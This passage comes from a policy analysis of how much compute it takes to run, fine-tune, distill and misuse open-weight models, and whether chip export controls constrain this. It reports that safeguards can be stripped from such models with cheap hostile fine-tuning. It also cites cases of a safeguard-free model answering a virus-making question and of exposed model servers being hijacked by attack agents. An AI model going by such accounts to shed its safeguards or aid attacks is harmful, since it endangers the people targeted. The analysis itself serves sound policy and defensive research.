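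A smaller model needs less hardware but can still be very slow. Unsloth's *Kimi K2 Thinking* describes running that trillion-parameter model at 1.8 bits per weight on one 24 GB graphics card with 256 GB of ordinary memory. The model generates 1 or 2 tokens a second, or less than one if it has to read weights from a disk.

### Models that fit on one card

Most people who run models at home choose a smaller one. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) names Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single RTX 5090 or even an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020. Osman, who runs a company that sells local AI systems, says that 27-billion-parameter models now surpass the largest version of Llama 3, which had 405 billion parameters. Qwen3.6-27B also beats a 397-billion-parameter model from the previous Qwen generation on some programming tests, though the larger model still scores higher on several tests of knowledge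 and reasoning.

GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, can run on NVIDIA's DGX Station, a workstation that fits under a desk, or on a server with eight professional graphics cards. It is clearly weaker than K3 on some long tasks. On the software engineering test DeepSWE, it scores 46 percent and K3 scores 67.5 percent.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a single gaming card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. To estimate this lag, it first calculated the largest model a card could hold, allowing 0.54 bytes per parameter, 6.6 GB for a text of about 8,000 tokens, and 2 GB for other software. The limits were about 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It then fitted one trend line to the scores of the best open models under those limits and another to the scores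 of frontier models, and measured the average time between the lines.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combined score) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' preferences) | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model, scored 74 percent on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, about the same as OpenAI's o1 in December 2024.

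Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. The longest lag in the table, on the test of users' preferences, supports this, because those preferences are harder to train for than a fixed set of questions. The four results are not independent, because the combined index includes the two question tests.

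Long reasoning also reduces the size of the model a graphics card can hold. Epoch AI estimates that a reasoning model writing 20,000 tokens needs about 15 GB of working memory, which leaves an RTX 5090 with room for roughly 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research up to late October 2026, has newer estimates for open-weight models as a whole, but not specifically for those that fit on a gaming card. Open-weight models trailed the frontier by four months on average in a May 2026 estimate, and by 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities in October. Models small enough for one card presumably trail by more, and GLM-5.2's result on DeepSWE suggests that the gap is widest on long tasks.

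### The falling price

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Fortune lists the price of a million output tokens from hosted models as $15 for K3, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Fable. Ten million output tokens from K3 cost $150, plus a charge for input. If costs kept falling 13-fold a year, reaching the same quality would cost about $12 after one year and less than a dollar after two.

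Someone who runs a model at home won't get all of that reduction, because part of it comes from newer chips and from serving many users at once. Better small models do help the owner of an old card, because they need less memory. Osman cites a study of 51 open models which found that the number of parameters needed for a given ability halved about every three and a half months. K3 has 70 times as many parameters as an RTX 5090 can hold, and closing that gap would take about six halvings. At that rate, a model as good as K3 would fit on one RTX 5090 around the spring of 2028. Osman forecasts that a model as good as GLM-5.2 will fit on one by late 2027. The study used older models and fairly short tests, so both dates could be much too early for long tasks.

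### Which hardware the export controls cover

All the data-center chips in K3's standard set-ups are well above the main export limit, a total processing performance of 4,800. The MI355X can do 10,100 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 40,400, and an H100 scores nearly 16,000. The license requirement covers China, other countries under a US arms embargo, companies from any of these countries operating abroad, and several more countries in the Middle East and Central Asia. Because the Diffusion Rule is not being enforced, the requirement does not apply to most buyers in Europe or Latin America.

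The top gaming cards are also over the limit. The RTX 5090 does about 1,676 trillion 4-bit operations a second without the speedup from skipping zeros, which multiplied by 4 bits gives about 6,700. The RTX 4090 exceeds the limit by a smaller margin. NVIDIA responded by making slower versions for China, the 4090 D and the 5090 D. The RTX 3090 is under half the limit but can run Qwen3.6-27B. The limits on AI chips also don't apply to ordinary memory modules or server processors, although Russia, Iran and a few other countries face much wider bans on electronics.

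A limit on arithmetic is a poor way to stop people from running models. The first 5090 D was slower at arithmetic than the original 5090 but had the same 32 GB of memory, so it could hold the same models, though a later version had only 24 GB. The H20, a data-center chip that NVIDIA made for China, was slow at arithmetic but had 96 GB of memory, more than the H100. The United States did not require an export license for it until April 2025, after Chinese companies had bought large numbers. Moonshot used H20s for some of its tests of K3.

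### Whether the controls bind on four kinds of actor

An individual can run a strong small model almost anywhere, because a card below the export limit is enough. Running K3 is harder, mainly because of the cost. Outside the restricted countries, no rule stops a private person from buying 32 H100s, but few could afford them. Most would rent them for a day or pay a host $150 for the 10 million tokens. The controls therefore do not constrain individuals, except perhaps someone in a restricted country who wants to run the full model privately on new chips.

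A criminal group could afford to rent the hardware, so the only obstacle would be an identity check by the cloud provider, which many groups could get around with a front company or a stolen account. A group that wanted complete privacy could run a small model on its own graphics cards or a compressed K3 on a server. Compute controls probably wouldn't stop such a group either, but that depends on whether these weaker models are good enough for the crime.

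Companies in most countries can buy or rent the hardware they need to run a public model. A Chinese company can run one copy of K3 on chips it already has, or pay Moonshot to run it. Compute controls limit the company when it wants to serve millions of customers.

A state can almost certainly run a few copies of a public model. One smuggling network moved $160 million of hardware, which would amount to 4,000 to 6,400 H100s at $25,000 to $40,000 per chip. That is enough for 125 to 200 copies of K3 at 32 chips each. Even a poor and isolated state could probably get the 32 chips for one copy. The controls start to limit what a state can do somewhere above that scale, when an army wants hundreds of thousands of agents. The exact point depends on how well the state's own chips run the model.

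Two measurements would settle most of the doubtful cases. Researchers could give the same dangerous tasks, with the same time limit, to the full K3, its 1-bit and 2-bit copies, and the best model that fits on one card, and record how often each succeeds. K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing software exploits, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). If the 1-bit copy came close to that score on a single server, controls on large clusters would do little to keep the ability from a criminal group. For states, researchers could measure how many tokens per second K3 produces per chip on Chinese-made and older NVIDIA chips, then multiply by the number of such chips each state has.

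## How much compute it takes to adapt or distill a public model

People who can run a public model can often train it further. Fine-tuning uses so little data compared with the original training that the number of operations is rarely the obstacle. Memory is a bigger obstacle, although engineers have found ways to reduce how much training needs. Making a model much more capable takes far more compute. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, used about three times as much compute to improve Kimi K2.5 as went into the original model.

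### The arithmetic of fine-tuning

Suppose someone fine-tunes Kimi K2 on 100 million tokens, or 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. The training formula gives 6 × 32 billion × 100 million, or 1.9 × 10^19 operations. Moonshot trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the fine-tuning takes 155,000 times less compute than the original training. One chip at the 4,800 export limit could do it in about 18 hours at peak speed.

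People rarely get the training settings right the first time. In their experiments on very small updates, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026, *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*) tried seven learning rates for each result and ran each one three times. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Even 21 runs of 100 million tokens each would take only about 1/7,400 of the compute used to train K2 originally.

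Companies also sell fine-tuning as a service. One such service, Tinker, charges $0.44 per million tokens for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model (Huynh 2026, *Tinker Model Pricing*), so 100 million tokens cost $44. The customer needs no chips, but the company running the service can refuse the job.

### Why training needs more memory

Training a model takes more memory than running it, because the computer must also store a gradient for every weight, a measure of how changing that weight would affect the error. The usual training algorithm, Adam, also keeps two running averages of past gradients for each weight. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe what their company, Applied Compute, had to store when it trained all of K3's weights. The totals follow from the number of weights, 2.8 trillion.

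| What the system stores | Bytes per parameter | Total for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the weights | 2 | 5.6 TB |
| More precise master copy | 4 | 11.2 TB |
| Two running averages | 4 | 11.2 TB |
| Gradients | 4 | 11.2 TB |

That adds up to about 39 TB, or 25 times the size of the files Moonshot released. The working copy alone would fill 20 B300 chips, and Applied Compute kept the rest in ordinary memory. It updated the weights in small batches to avoid storing most of the gradients at once. It also rewrote a calculation that used more than 100 GB on each chip for intermediate results. Together these changes cut the number of chips it needed by about 40 percent.

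Even small models take far more memory to train in full than to run. Training every weight of a 27-billion-parameter model takes 378 GB at 14 bytes per parameter, while a 4-bit copy runs in 13.5 GB. Someone with one gaming card could run the model but not train all its weights.

### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small add-on. A model's weights are arranged in large tables of numbers called matrices. For each matrix W, the developer trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to the original:

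- W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W has N rows and N columns, it contains N² weights. B has N rows and r columns, where r is called the rank, and A has r rows and N columns, so together they contain 2Nr weights. With N = 7,168, K3's internal width, and a rank of 8, the add-on has about 115,000 weights, compared with 51 million in the original matrix. Only the add-on needs gradients and running averages.

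LoRA also saves about a third of the arithmetic, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by Thinking Machines, the AI company that runs Tinker. Ordinary training does three multiplications of about equal size for each matrix. One produces the output, one passes the error back to earlier layers, and one works out how the matrix should change. LoRA replaces the last with much smaller calculations, so the 6 in the training formula falls to a little over 4. Training all the weights usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model, whereas LoRA takes only slightly more than running it.

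An add-on can therefore be trained on modest hardware. KVCache-AI's *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration* describes software that fine-tunes the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 on two to four RTX 4090 gaming cards. The cards hold about 70 GB between them, and the model's experts are stored in 1.2 to 1.3 TB of ordinary memory. After fine-tuning on a collection of African medical questions, the model's accuracy on the multiple-choice ones rose from 58 to 79 percent.

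The system processes only 40 tokens a second, so one pass through 10,000 examples of 512 tokens would take about a day and a half, and 100 million tokens would take 29 days. Someone willing to wait that long could do it with cards only slightly above the export limit.

### Behavior, knowledge and general ability

The compute needed to adapt a model depends largely on what someone wants to change. Changing its behavior, such as its tone or the format of its answers, takes the least compute because the model already has the underlying ability. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, provided that LoRA was applied to all the model's layers.

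Adding knowledge takes far more text. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied programming and mathematics using either about 100,000 prompt-response pairs or about 20 billion tokens of ordinary text. Training a model of K2's size on 20 billion tokens takes 3.8 × 10^21 operations, 200 times as many as the 100-million-token job.

A small add-on may also lack the capacity for that much text. Thinking Machines cites research showing that a model can store about 2 bits of information per parameter, and estimates that memorizing text takes roughly 1 bit per token. One of its larger add-ons for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had 700 million parameters, enough to memorize about 1.4 billion tokens. A model can learn from text without memorizing it, so this figure understates how much the add-on can absorb. But in the experiments, learning slowed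 once the data exceeded an add-on's capacity.

Raising a model's general ability usually involves reinforcement learning. The changes to the weights can be tiny, because each attempt at a task provides only about one bit of information, namely whether it succeeded. Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which provided roughly 320,000 bits. Even the smallest ordinary add-on set of weights for that model had 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that information.

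Morris and colleagues went much further and trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes). They report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 76 to 91 percent on grade-school mathematics problems. The gain may be much smaller, because another comparison in the paper puts the model at 88 percent before this training. Across six mathematics tests, most of them harder, the average rose from 40 to 50 percent with 13 trained numbers, and to 55 percent when training changed all 7.6 billion. Qwen's original training data may have included similar problems, which would make the models unusually easy to improve.

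A 26-byte update can still take a lot of compute, because the full model has to generate every attempt used in training. Each token takes about 2 operations per active parameter to generate and up to 6 more to train on. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, on about 5.3 million attempts. If each attempt had 10,000 tokens, the same training on a model of K2's size would take up to 1.4 × 10^22 operations (8 operations × 32 billion active parameters × 53 billion tokens). That is about half a percent of the compute used for K2's original training, but 700 times the compute for the 100-million-token job.

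Recent hardware makes such training quick even on very large models. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes a 12-hour training run with an add-on for K3 on 64 GB300 chips. K3's score on the 2024 AIME, a US high-school mathematics contest, rose from 43.3 to 76.7 percent. The starting score is suspiciously low for such a strong model, perhaps because the test set-up restricted the model. The run is therefore weak evidence of how much K3 can improve, though it is good evidence that 64 chips are enough to train it this way.

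Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or mostly makes a model more reliable at things it can already do occasionally. A model that never succeeds at a task gets no signal to learn from. If training only made the model more reliable, its success rate on a single attempt would rise, but its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts would hardly change. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) found that both improved during training, which suggests that enough reinforcement learning can extend what a public model can do.

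### Products built on public models

Cursor's coding model, Composer 2, is the best-documented commercial product built on a public model. Cursor released it in March 2026 and confirmed that it was based on Kimi K2.5 after users noticed references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that about a quarter of the compute used to train the finished model went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training.

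Cursor continued training Kimi K2.5 on a large collection of mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks, with the same tools its customers use. The table gives the percentage scores Cursor measured before and after.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (tasks from Cursor's own engineers) | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (work on a computer's command line) | 47.3 | 61.7 |
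| SWE-bench Multilingual (fixing bugs in public software) | 65.1 | 73.7 |

On CursorBench, Composer 2 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (58.2) and came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (63.9). The test favors Cursor, which designed both the test and Composer 2's training around the same kind of work. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Moonshot reported 73.0 for its own model, so most of Composer 2's gain there could come from differences in how Cursor and Moonshot ran the test.

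According to Cursor's *Composer* page, the company itself supplied 85 percent of the compute for Composer 2.5, a later version built on the same base. K2 took about 3 × 10^24 operations. If K2.5 took at least as much, Cursor added at least 9 × 10^24 operations for Composer 2 and 1.7 × 10^25 for Composer 2.5. A thousand chips at the export limit, running at peak speed, would need most of a year to perform 9 × 10^24 operations.

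Cursor used NVIDIA's B300 chips for the first stage and spread the production run across three regions. It is training its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. The public weights let Cursor start from a strong model, but it still needed many advanced chips to compete with the leading laboratories.

Applied Compute did more modest work on K3, training a coding agent on one long, difficult task. Within a day, the agent matched the performance that a model with around 300 billion parameters had reached over several days. Feng and Bertoncini have noticed more generally that larger models improve faster on new tasks. If so, each bigger public release may take less time to adapt, even though it needs more memory.

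### How distillation works

Distillation lets a developer pass on some of a strong model's abilities to a smaller one that needs less hardware. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. The developer collects questions or tasks in the area of interest.
2. The stronger model, called the teacher, answers them, often writing out its reasoning.
3. The developer discards bad answers, for instance by checking mathematics against known solutions or running the code.
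4. The smaller model, called the student, trains on the remaining answers.

In the last step, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

- Loss = −Σ log p(next token | question and earlier tokens)

Here p is the probability the student assigns to the token the teacher wrote, and the sum is over every token in the answer. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

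Someone with the teacher's weights can train the student on more than the text of the teacher's answers. At every point in an answer, a language model calculates a probability for each token it could write next, and a student can learn from all of these probabilities instead of only the chosen token. Companies that sell access to a closed model can withhold the probabilities, but anyone can calculate them from public weights.

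The probabilities also allow another method, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores every token. Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that this matched reinforcement learning with 9 to 30 times less compute. The likely reason is that the student gets feedback on thousands of tokens in each answer, while reinforcement learning gives it a single score for the whole answer. The method requires an existing capable teacher, which in these experiments was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model teaching one with 8 billion.

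### The R1 and s1 experiments

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, along with smaller models distilled from it. The training set for distillation contained 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the scores of R1 and four of the distilled models, all based on Qwen2.5. The last two columns are calculated from the memory and training formulas, assuming 4-bit weights and one pass through the data.

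| Model | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | Memory for weights | Training time on one chip at the export limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (671 billion parameters) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 336 GB | — |
| 32-billion student | 72.6% | 62.1% | 16 GB | 30 days |
| 14-billion student | 69.7% | 59.1% | 7 GB | 13 days |
| 7-billion student | 55.5% | 49.1% | 3.5 GB | 6.5 days |
| 1.5-billion student | 28.9% | 33.8% | 0.8 GB | 1.4 days |

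The 32-billion-parameter student kept most of R1's score on both tests and needed about a twentieth of the memory. Training it took roughly 8 × 10^20 operations, and generating the examples with R1 took another 3 × 10^20. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24. The distillation figures leave out the large amount of compute Alibaba had already used to train the Qwen models that the students started from, though Alibaba had published those models' weights too.

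The s1 experiment by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, also published in early 2025, used only a small set of examples and had the model reason for longer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites it as evidence that simple changes can push a model well beyond the abilities its developer advertised. Morris and colleagues cite other research that found a thousand examples are enough for some reasoning tasks.

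Developers have since made distillation a routine part of training. Olmo 3, built partly with distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. In comparisons that Epoch AI cites, people preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

### What distillation cannot transfer

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation cuts the compute needed for a broad range of abilities by a factor of several, but probably not by the factor of ten that would let a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute keep up with them. The reduction is much larger for narrow abilities. On science questions, the student models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 matched models with several times more original training, and on competition mathematics they matched models with at least hundreds of times more.

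This difference matters for misuse. A company that wants to compete with the best general assistant has to match it at almost everything, and distillation alone probably won't be enough. Someone who wants one particular skill can distill it with much less compute, if they have access to a teacher model that has the skill and will answer their prompts.

Small student models can also store less knowledge. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. OpenAI's small models do worse on tests that require recalling many facts. Distilled models also often do better on popular benchmarks than in general use.

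The ability to do long tasks is also harder to transfer. A student model that copies good solutions gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, so developers generally have to add large-scale reinforcement learning in realistic environments. Building those environments takes work that chips can't replace. For Composer 2, Cursor ran programming tasks in virtual machines, and each cluster could manage hundreds of thousands of them.

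Distillation is also mainly a way of catching up, because a laboratory that trains only on other models' answers will usually gain an ability after those models have it. The leading laboratories can withhold their best models or offer them only to selected customers, but Chinese companies' alleged use of Claude suggests that paid access can be enough to collect large amounts of training data.

### Can developers make safeguards last?

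People can remove the safeguards of public models with little compute. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review by Stephen Casper and colleagues of the field as of late 2025, therefore examines whether developers could build more durable safeguards.

The most promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the original training data. An attacker then has to add the missing knowledge, which is harder than changing the behavior of a model that contains the knowledge but was trained to refuse. In one study, filtering took less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Some filtered models have withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning.

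How well filtering training data works depends on the subject and the method. Filtering out whole areas of science seems to work better than filtering out bad manners or very specialized topics. One attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge. A filtered model can also still answer dangerous questions if someone gives it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer.

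Developers have also tried to train finished models to resist tampering. They often report that their methods withstand thousands of hostile examples or more, but in outside testing the best methods have held up for only around several hundred training steps. Casper and colleagues doubt that even much stronger resistance would create a serious compute barrier, since thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle, but nobody knows how much bigger.

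Few developers report using these methods. Casper and colleagues looked at the most downloaded model families that ten organizations released between January and October 2025. Six organizations at least briefly mentioned considering safety when choosing training data. Only OpenAI reported testing how its model behaved after hostile fine-tuning, and none mentioned training a model to resist it. Some may have done so without publishing it.

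### Where adaptation stops being cheap

The table compares the main examples for a model the size of Kimi K2. The times assume that chips run at peak speed, so real jobs would take longer. Reinforcement learning would be especially slow because it involves generating text, which chips do much less efficiently than processing existing text.

| Job | Operations | Time on one chip at the export limit |
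|---|---|---|
| Changing behavior with 100 million tokens | 1.9 × 10^19 | 18 hours |
| Distilling from 4 billion tokens | 7.7 × 10^20 | 30 days |
| Adding knowledge from 20 billion tokens | 3.8 × 10^21 | 5 months |
| Reinforcement learning with 5.3 million attempts | 1.4 × 10^22 | 17 months |
| Cursor's own training for Composer 2 | At least 9 × 10^24 | At least 950 years |

Adaptation starts to require a lot of compute somewhere between the last two rows, which differ by a factor of more than 600. At peak speed, sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered, could do the reinforcement learning in about ten days but would need nearly 18 years for Cursor's training. The treaty's separate limit on further training, 10^23 operations, also falls between the two rows.

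Chip controls therefore can't do much to stop a criminal group or a small company from changing a public model's behavior or teaching it a narrow skill. They can still hold back a laboratory in a restricted country that wants to turn a public model into one that rivals the best closed models. It is unclear how much of Composer 2's improvement Cursor could have achieved with 1 percent of the compute.

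Researchers could measure how much compute adaptation takes by adapting one public model with budgets from 10^19 to 10^24 operations, each ten times the last. At each budget, they would compare fine-tuning on examples, distillation from a stronger model, and reinforcement learning. They would test the results on tasks that the original model sometimes completes and on others that it never completes in a thousand attempts. Controls on large clusters would still offer some protection against a dangerous task if adapting the model to do it took more than 10^23 operations, but almost none if 10^20 were enough.

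Cursor has already run a small version of this experiment, training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on three different amounts of code and then giving each version the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning also earned higher rewards during it. The largest run in the full experiment would occupy a hundred chips at the export limit for about a year, so few academic groups could afford it. Cursor could supply much of the data for the most expensive runs by publishing how Composer's scores rose with the number of operations used.

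## Whether serious harm needs much compute

People can run and adapt a public model with modest hardware, so the protection that chip controls still give depends on how much work a harmful act takes. Extending the inference formula to a whole operation gives a rough estimate:

- Compute for a harm ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per attempt × number of attempts

The attempts include repeated tries at one target and tries at different targets. Harms fall into three classes, depending on how large these numbers have to be:

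- One good answer is enough. Examples are advice on making a biological weapon, or a working attack on software that millions of people use.
- The harm takes a campaign of modest size, such as email fraud against one company or some tens of thousands of political posts from fake accounts.
- The damage rises with scale, as in mass surveillance or drone swarms.

Hacking can belong to any of these classes, since an attacker may want one particular victim or thousands.

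### Biology after the advice

A long conversation about making a pathogen might take a million tokens. Generating them with a 27-billion-parameter model would take 5.4 × 10^16 operations, or three minutes at peak speed on one chip at the 4,800 export limit. A gaming card would need several hours, because memory speed limits how fast it can generate text. Ord pointed out that someone who needs only a few answers can also use far more inference on each.

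Public models will sometimes give such advice. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without its safeguards how to make a dangerous virus, and the model answered. We don't know from this account whether the answer was correct or whether a beginner could have followed it.

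Someone with good instructions still has several physical things to do:

1. Get the materials and equipment.
2. Make the agent in a laboratory, which takes tacit knowledge, the kind of skill that people pick up through practice.
3. Spread it.

In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese researchers, Kyle Chan argues that AI could help with all of these. He considers dispersal a key bottleneck that AI might ease, and he is particularly worried about specialized tools for designing proteins and viral vectors. Such tools can take little compute to train, as AlphaFold did. Qi Haotian thinks AI-assisted design is most dangerous when combined with weak laboratory oversight, easy access to materials across borders, and tacit knowledge that people share online.

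Governments can intervene at points other than chips. Michael O'Hanlon suggests screening people who want to use advanced DNA and RNA synthesis tools. He also warns that biological laboratories are harder to inspect than nuclear sites because they are not as large or distinctive.

Once a public model can give the advice, chip controls do not restrict the advice itself. Nobody can tell from a compute estimate how much the advice helps. Researchers could find out with a randomized trial in which beginners attempt harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills. One group would use only a search engine, another a small public model without safeguards, and a third the largest public model with a generous token budget. If the group with the small model did as well as the group with the large one, even very strict chip controls would add nothing at this stage. If only the large model with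 the generous budget helped, controls might at least raise the cost of getting that help.

### Campaigns of modest size

Prateek Puri of RAND, an American research organization, made the most detailed estimate of how much compute ordinary criminal and political campaigns require. In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Puri argues that rules aimed at large amounts of compute leave serious gaps for small models (those with fewer than 30 billion parameters).

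The study uses the scores of more than 5,000 open models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, averaged over six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. For each date, Puri took the models that had passed a given score and found the 25th percentile of their sizes. By this measure, the size needed to score 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year. That score was middling, as the best model on the leaderboard had 52 percent, and the data seem to end in spring 2025. But the study that Osman cites found almost the same annual rate, with the necessary size halving every three and a half months.

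Puri then modelled four kinds of campaign on historical cases: fraudulent emails to the staff of one company, political posts from a network of fake accounts, phone fraud with a cloned voice, and fake sexual images for blackmail. The company in the email case lost over $46 million. The network in the political case had 13,000 accounts, which posted about 65,000 messages in two weeks around the Brexit referendum.

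Puri split each campaign into pieces of text, sound and images, and measured how much compute each piece took on a V100, an NVIDIA data-center chip from 2017. Puri then ran many simulations with different message lengths, model sizes and durations, took the range that covered 95 percent of the results, and raised its upper limit tenfold in case the attackers also used AI for background research or had the model reason at length.

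Even so, ten V100s had more than enough computing power for every campaign. The export controls don't cover the V100, and ten cost a few thousand dollars on eBay. Most of the estimated range for each campaign fell within what a single V100 or a high-end Apple desktop chip could do.

### Ordinary work that needs as much compute

A government could respond by restricting much weaker chips. Puri estimated the compute needed for five ordinary jobs to see what that would disrupt. The table compares them with the two text campaigns, whose figures come from the inference formula and the ranges in Puri's simulations.

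| Job | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-person call center | 10–100 |
| Screening a day's email for 1,000 employees | 100–1,000 |
| **Fraudulent emails to one company's staff** | 1,000–750,000 |
| **Political posts from fake accounts** | 10,000–600,000 |
| Recognizing objects for a self-driving car for four hours | 10,000–100,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000–1 million |
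| Training a recommendation system once | 1–10 million |

By these figures, the call center and the email screening take less compute than either text campaign, contrary to Puri's claim that every ordinary job takes more than every campaign. Puri's argument still holds, because the amounts of compute needed for harmful and ordinary work overlap so much. A limit low enough to prevent the email fraud would also stop a biology laboratory from predicting protein structures and an online shop from training its recommendation system.

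One chip at the export limit could do the computing for the largest text campaign in 42 minutes at peak speed, or in seven hours with Puri's tenfold margin.

### Are small models good enough?

All of this assumes that a model under 30 billion parameters can cause serious harm, which Puri concedes nobody has fully proved. The evidence is fairly good for persuasion and fakes. In one experiment, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group and matched many larger models. In others, people identified fake faces and voices only about 60 percent of the time. The evidence on fraudulent emails is less direct. Researchers found that emails by Claude 3.5, a closed model, were as persuasive as those by human experts, and Puri notes that open models with under 32 billion parameters have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in a ranking based on users' preferences.

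The conclusion doesn't depend much on this assumption. The largest version of the email campaign needs 12.5 million tokens, which would cost about $190 at Moonshot's price for K3. Attackers are more likely to run short of other things, such as access to accounts. Puri's email simulation assumes that they have already broken into the company's email accounts, and the political campaign needed thousands of accounts on a social network. It is also hard to say how much damage a given number of posts does. Puri treats the Brexit case as a campaign that people think influenced a major political event, but the number of posts doesn't show how many votes they changed.

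Chip controls therefore do not constrain campaigns of this size. Researchers could test this by sending simulated fraudulent emails to employees who had agreed to take part, some written by a small model and some by the strongest public one, and comparing how many people respond. The conclusion would change only if the small model's emails almost never got a response. If they were a tenth as effective, a fraudster could compensate by sending ten times as many on the same hardware, though at a greater risk of being noticed.

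### Criminals who run their own models

If the hardware is so cheap, criminals should already be running public models themselves, but security companies disagree about how many do. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found growing interest but limited use. Forum users wanted private models to avoid moderation and account bans, but estimated that a good set-up would cost $5,000 to $50,000. One seller of hacking tools called running models locally "more of a burden than something productive". The makers of RAPTOR, an open-source security tool, tested commercial and local models on writing exploit code. The commercial models reliably wrote code that compiled, for about three cents per vulnerability, while the local models' code was often broken.

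Flashpoint (2026), another security company, says that in the first half of 2026 criminals moved on from this experimental stage and now have the skills and software to run customized models on their own machines. Both accounts may be right, because Check Point Research covered only January and February, and open-weight models improved quickly after that. Flashpoint describes what tools are available more than what criminals have achieved with them. Forums are also a poor guide to skilled attackers, who leave fewer traces there.

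Some attackers avoid the cost of hardware by using other people's. Ollama is a program for running models on home or office machines, and one wrong setting exposes it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, produced with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 exposed machines in 130 countries over 293 days. Nearly half could use software tools as well as write text, and at least 201 had instructions that switched off a model's safeguards. Many machines appeared only briefly, but about 5,000 combined high capability with 87 percent average uptime. If each wrote 10 tokens a second, they could produce almost 4 billion tokens a day, hundreds of times what Puri's largest text campaign needs.

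That study measured the opportunity, and there are also cases of people taking it. In June 2026 the security company Sysdig watched someone use an exposed Ollama server to run an automated hacking tool, which scanned a target, looked up its known vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and tried to break in. The tool relied on the model for decisions at every step. The person was testing it on a commercial practice range, and Sysdig could not tell whether the purpose was research or crime. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026), published in October, describes a clearer case of crime, in which an AI agent takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Export controls don't affect this kind of theft, because the chips' owners bought them legally.

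Other attackers have used models with public weights, but it is unclear who hosted the models. Poireault (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, reports on one person in Zhuhai who connected an open-source agent to a DeepSeek model. The agent chose vulnerabilities and tried to exploit three of them by itself, but all three attempts failed. The hacker had more success by hand and took data from one system, but did not fully compromise any intended target. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that groups linked to the Chinese state more than doubled their attacks after they began delegating routine tasks to AI and using it to develop malicious software.

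By November, attackers were increasingly deploying frameworks in which several agents work together on their own, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that one such framework exploited software flaws in real attacks.

### Kimi K3's hacking ability

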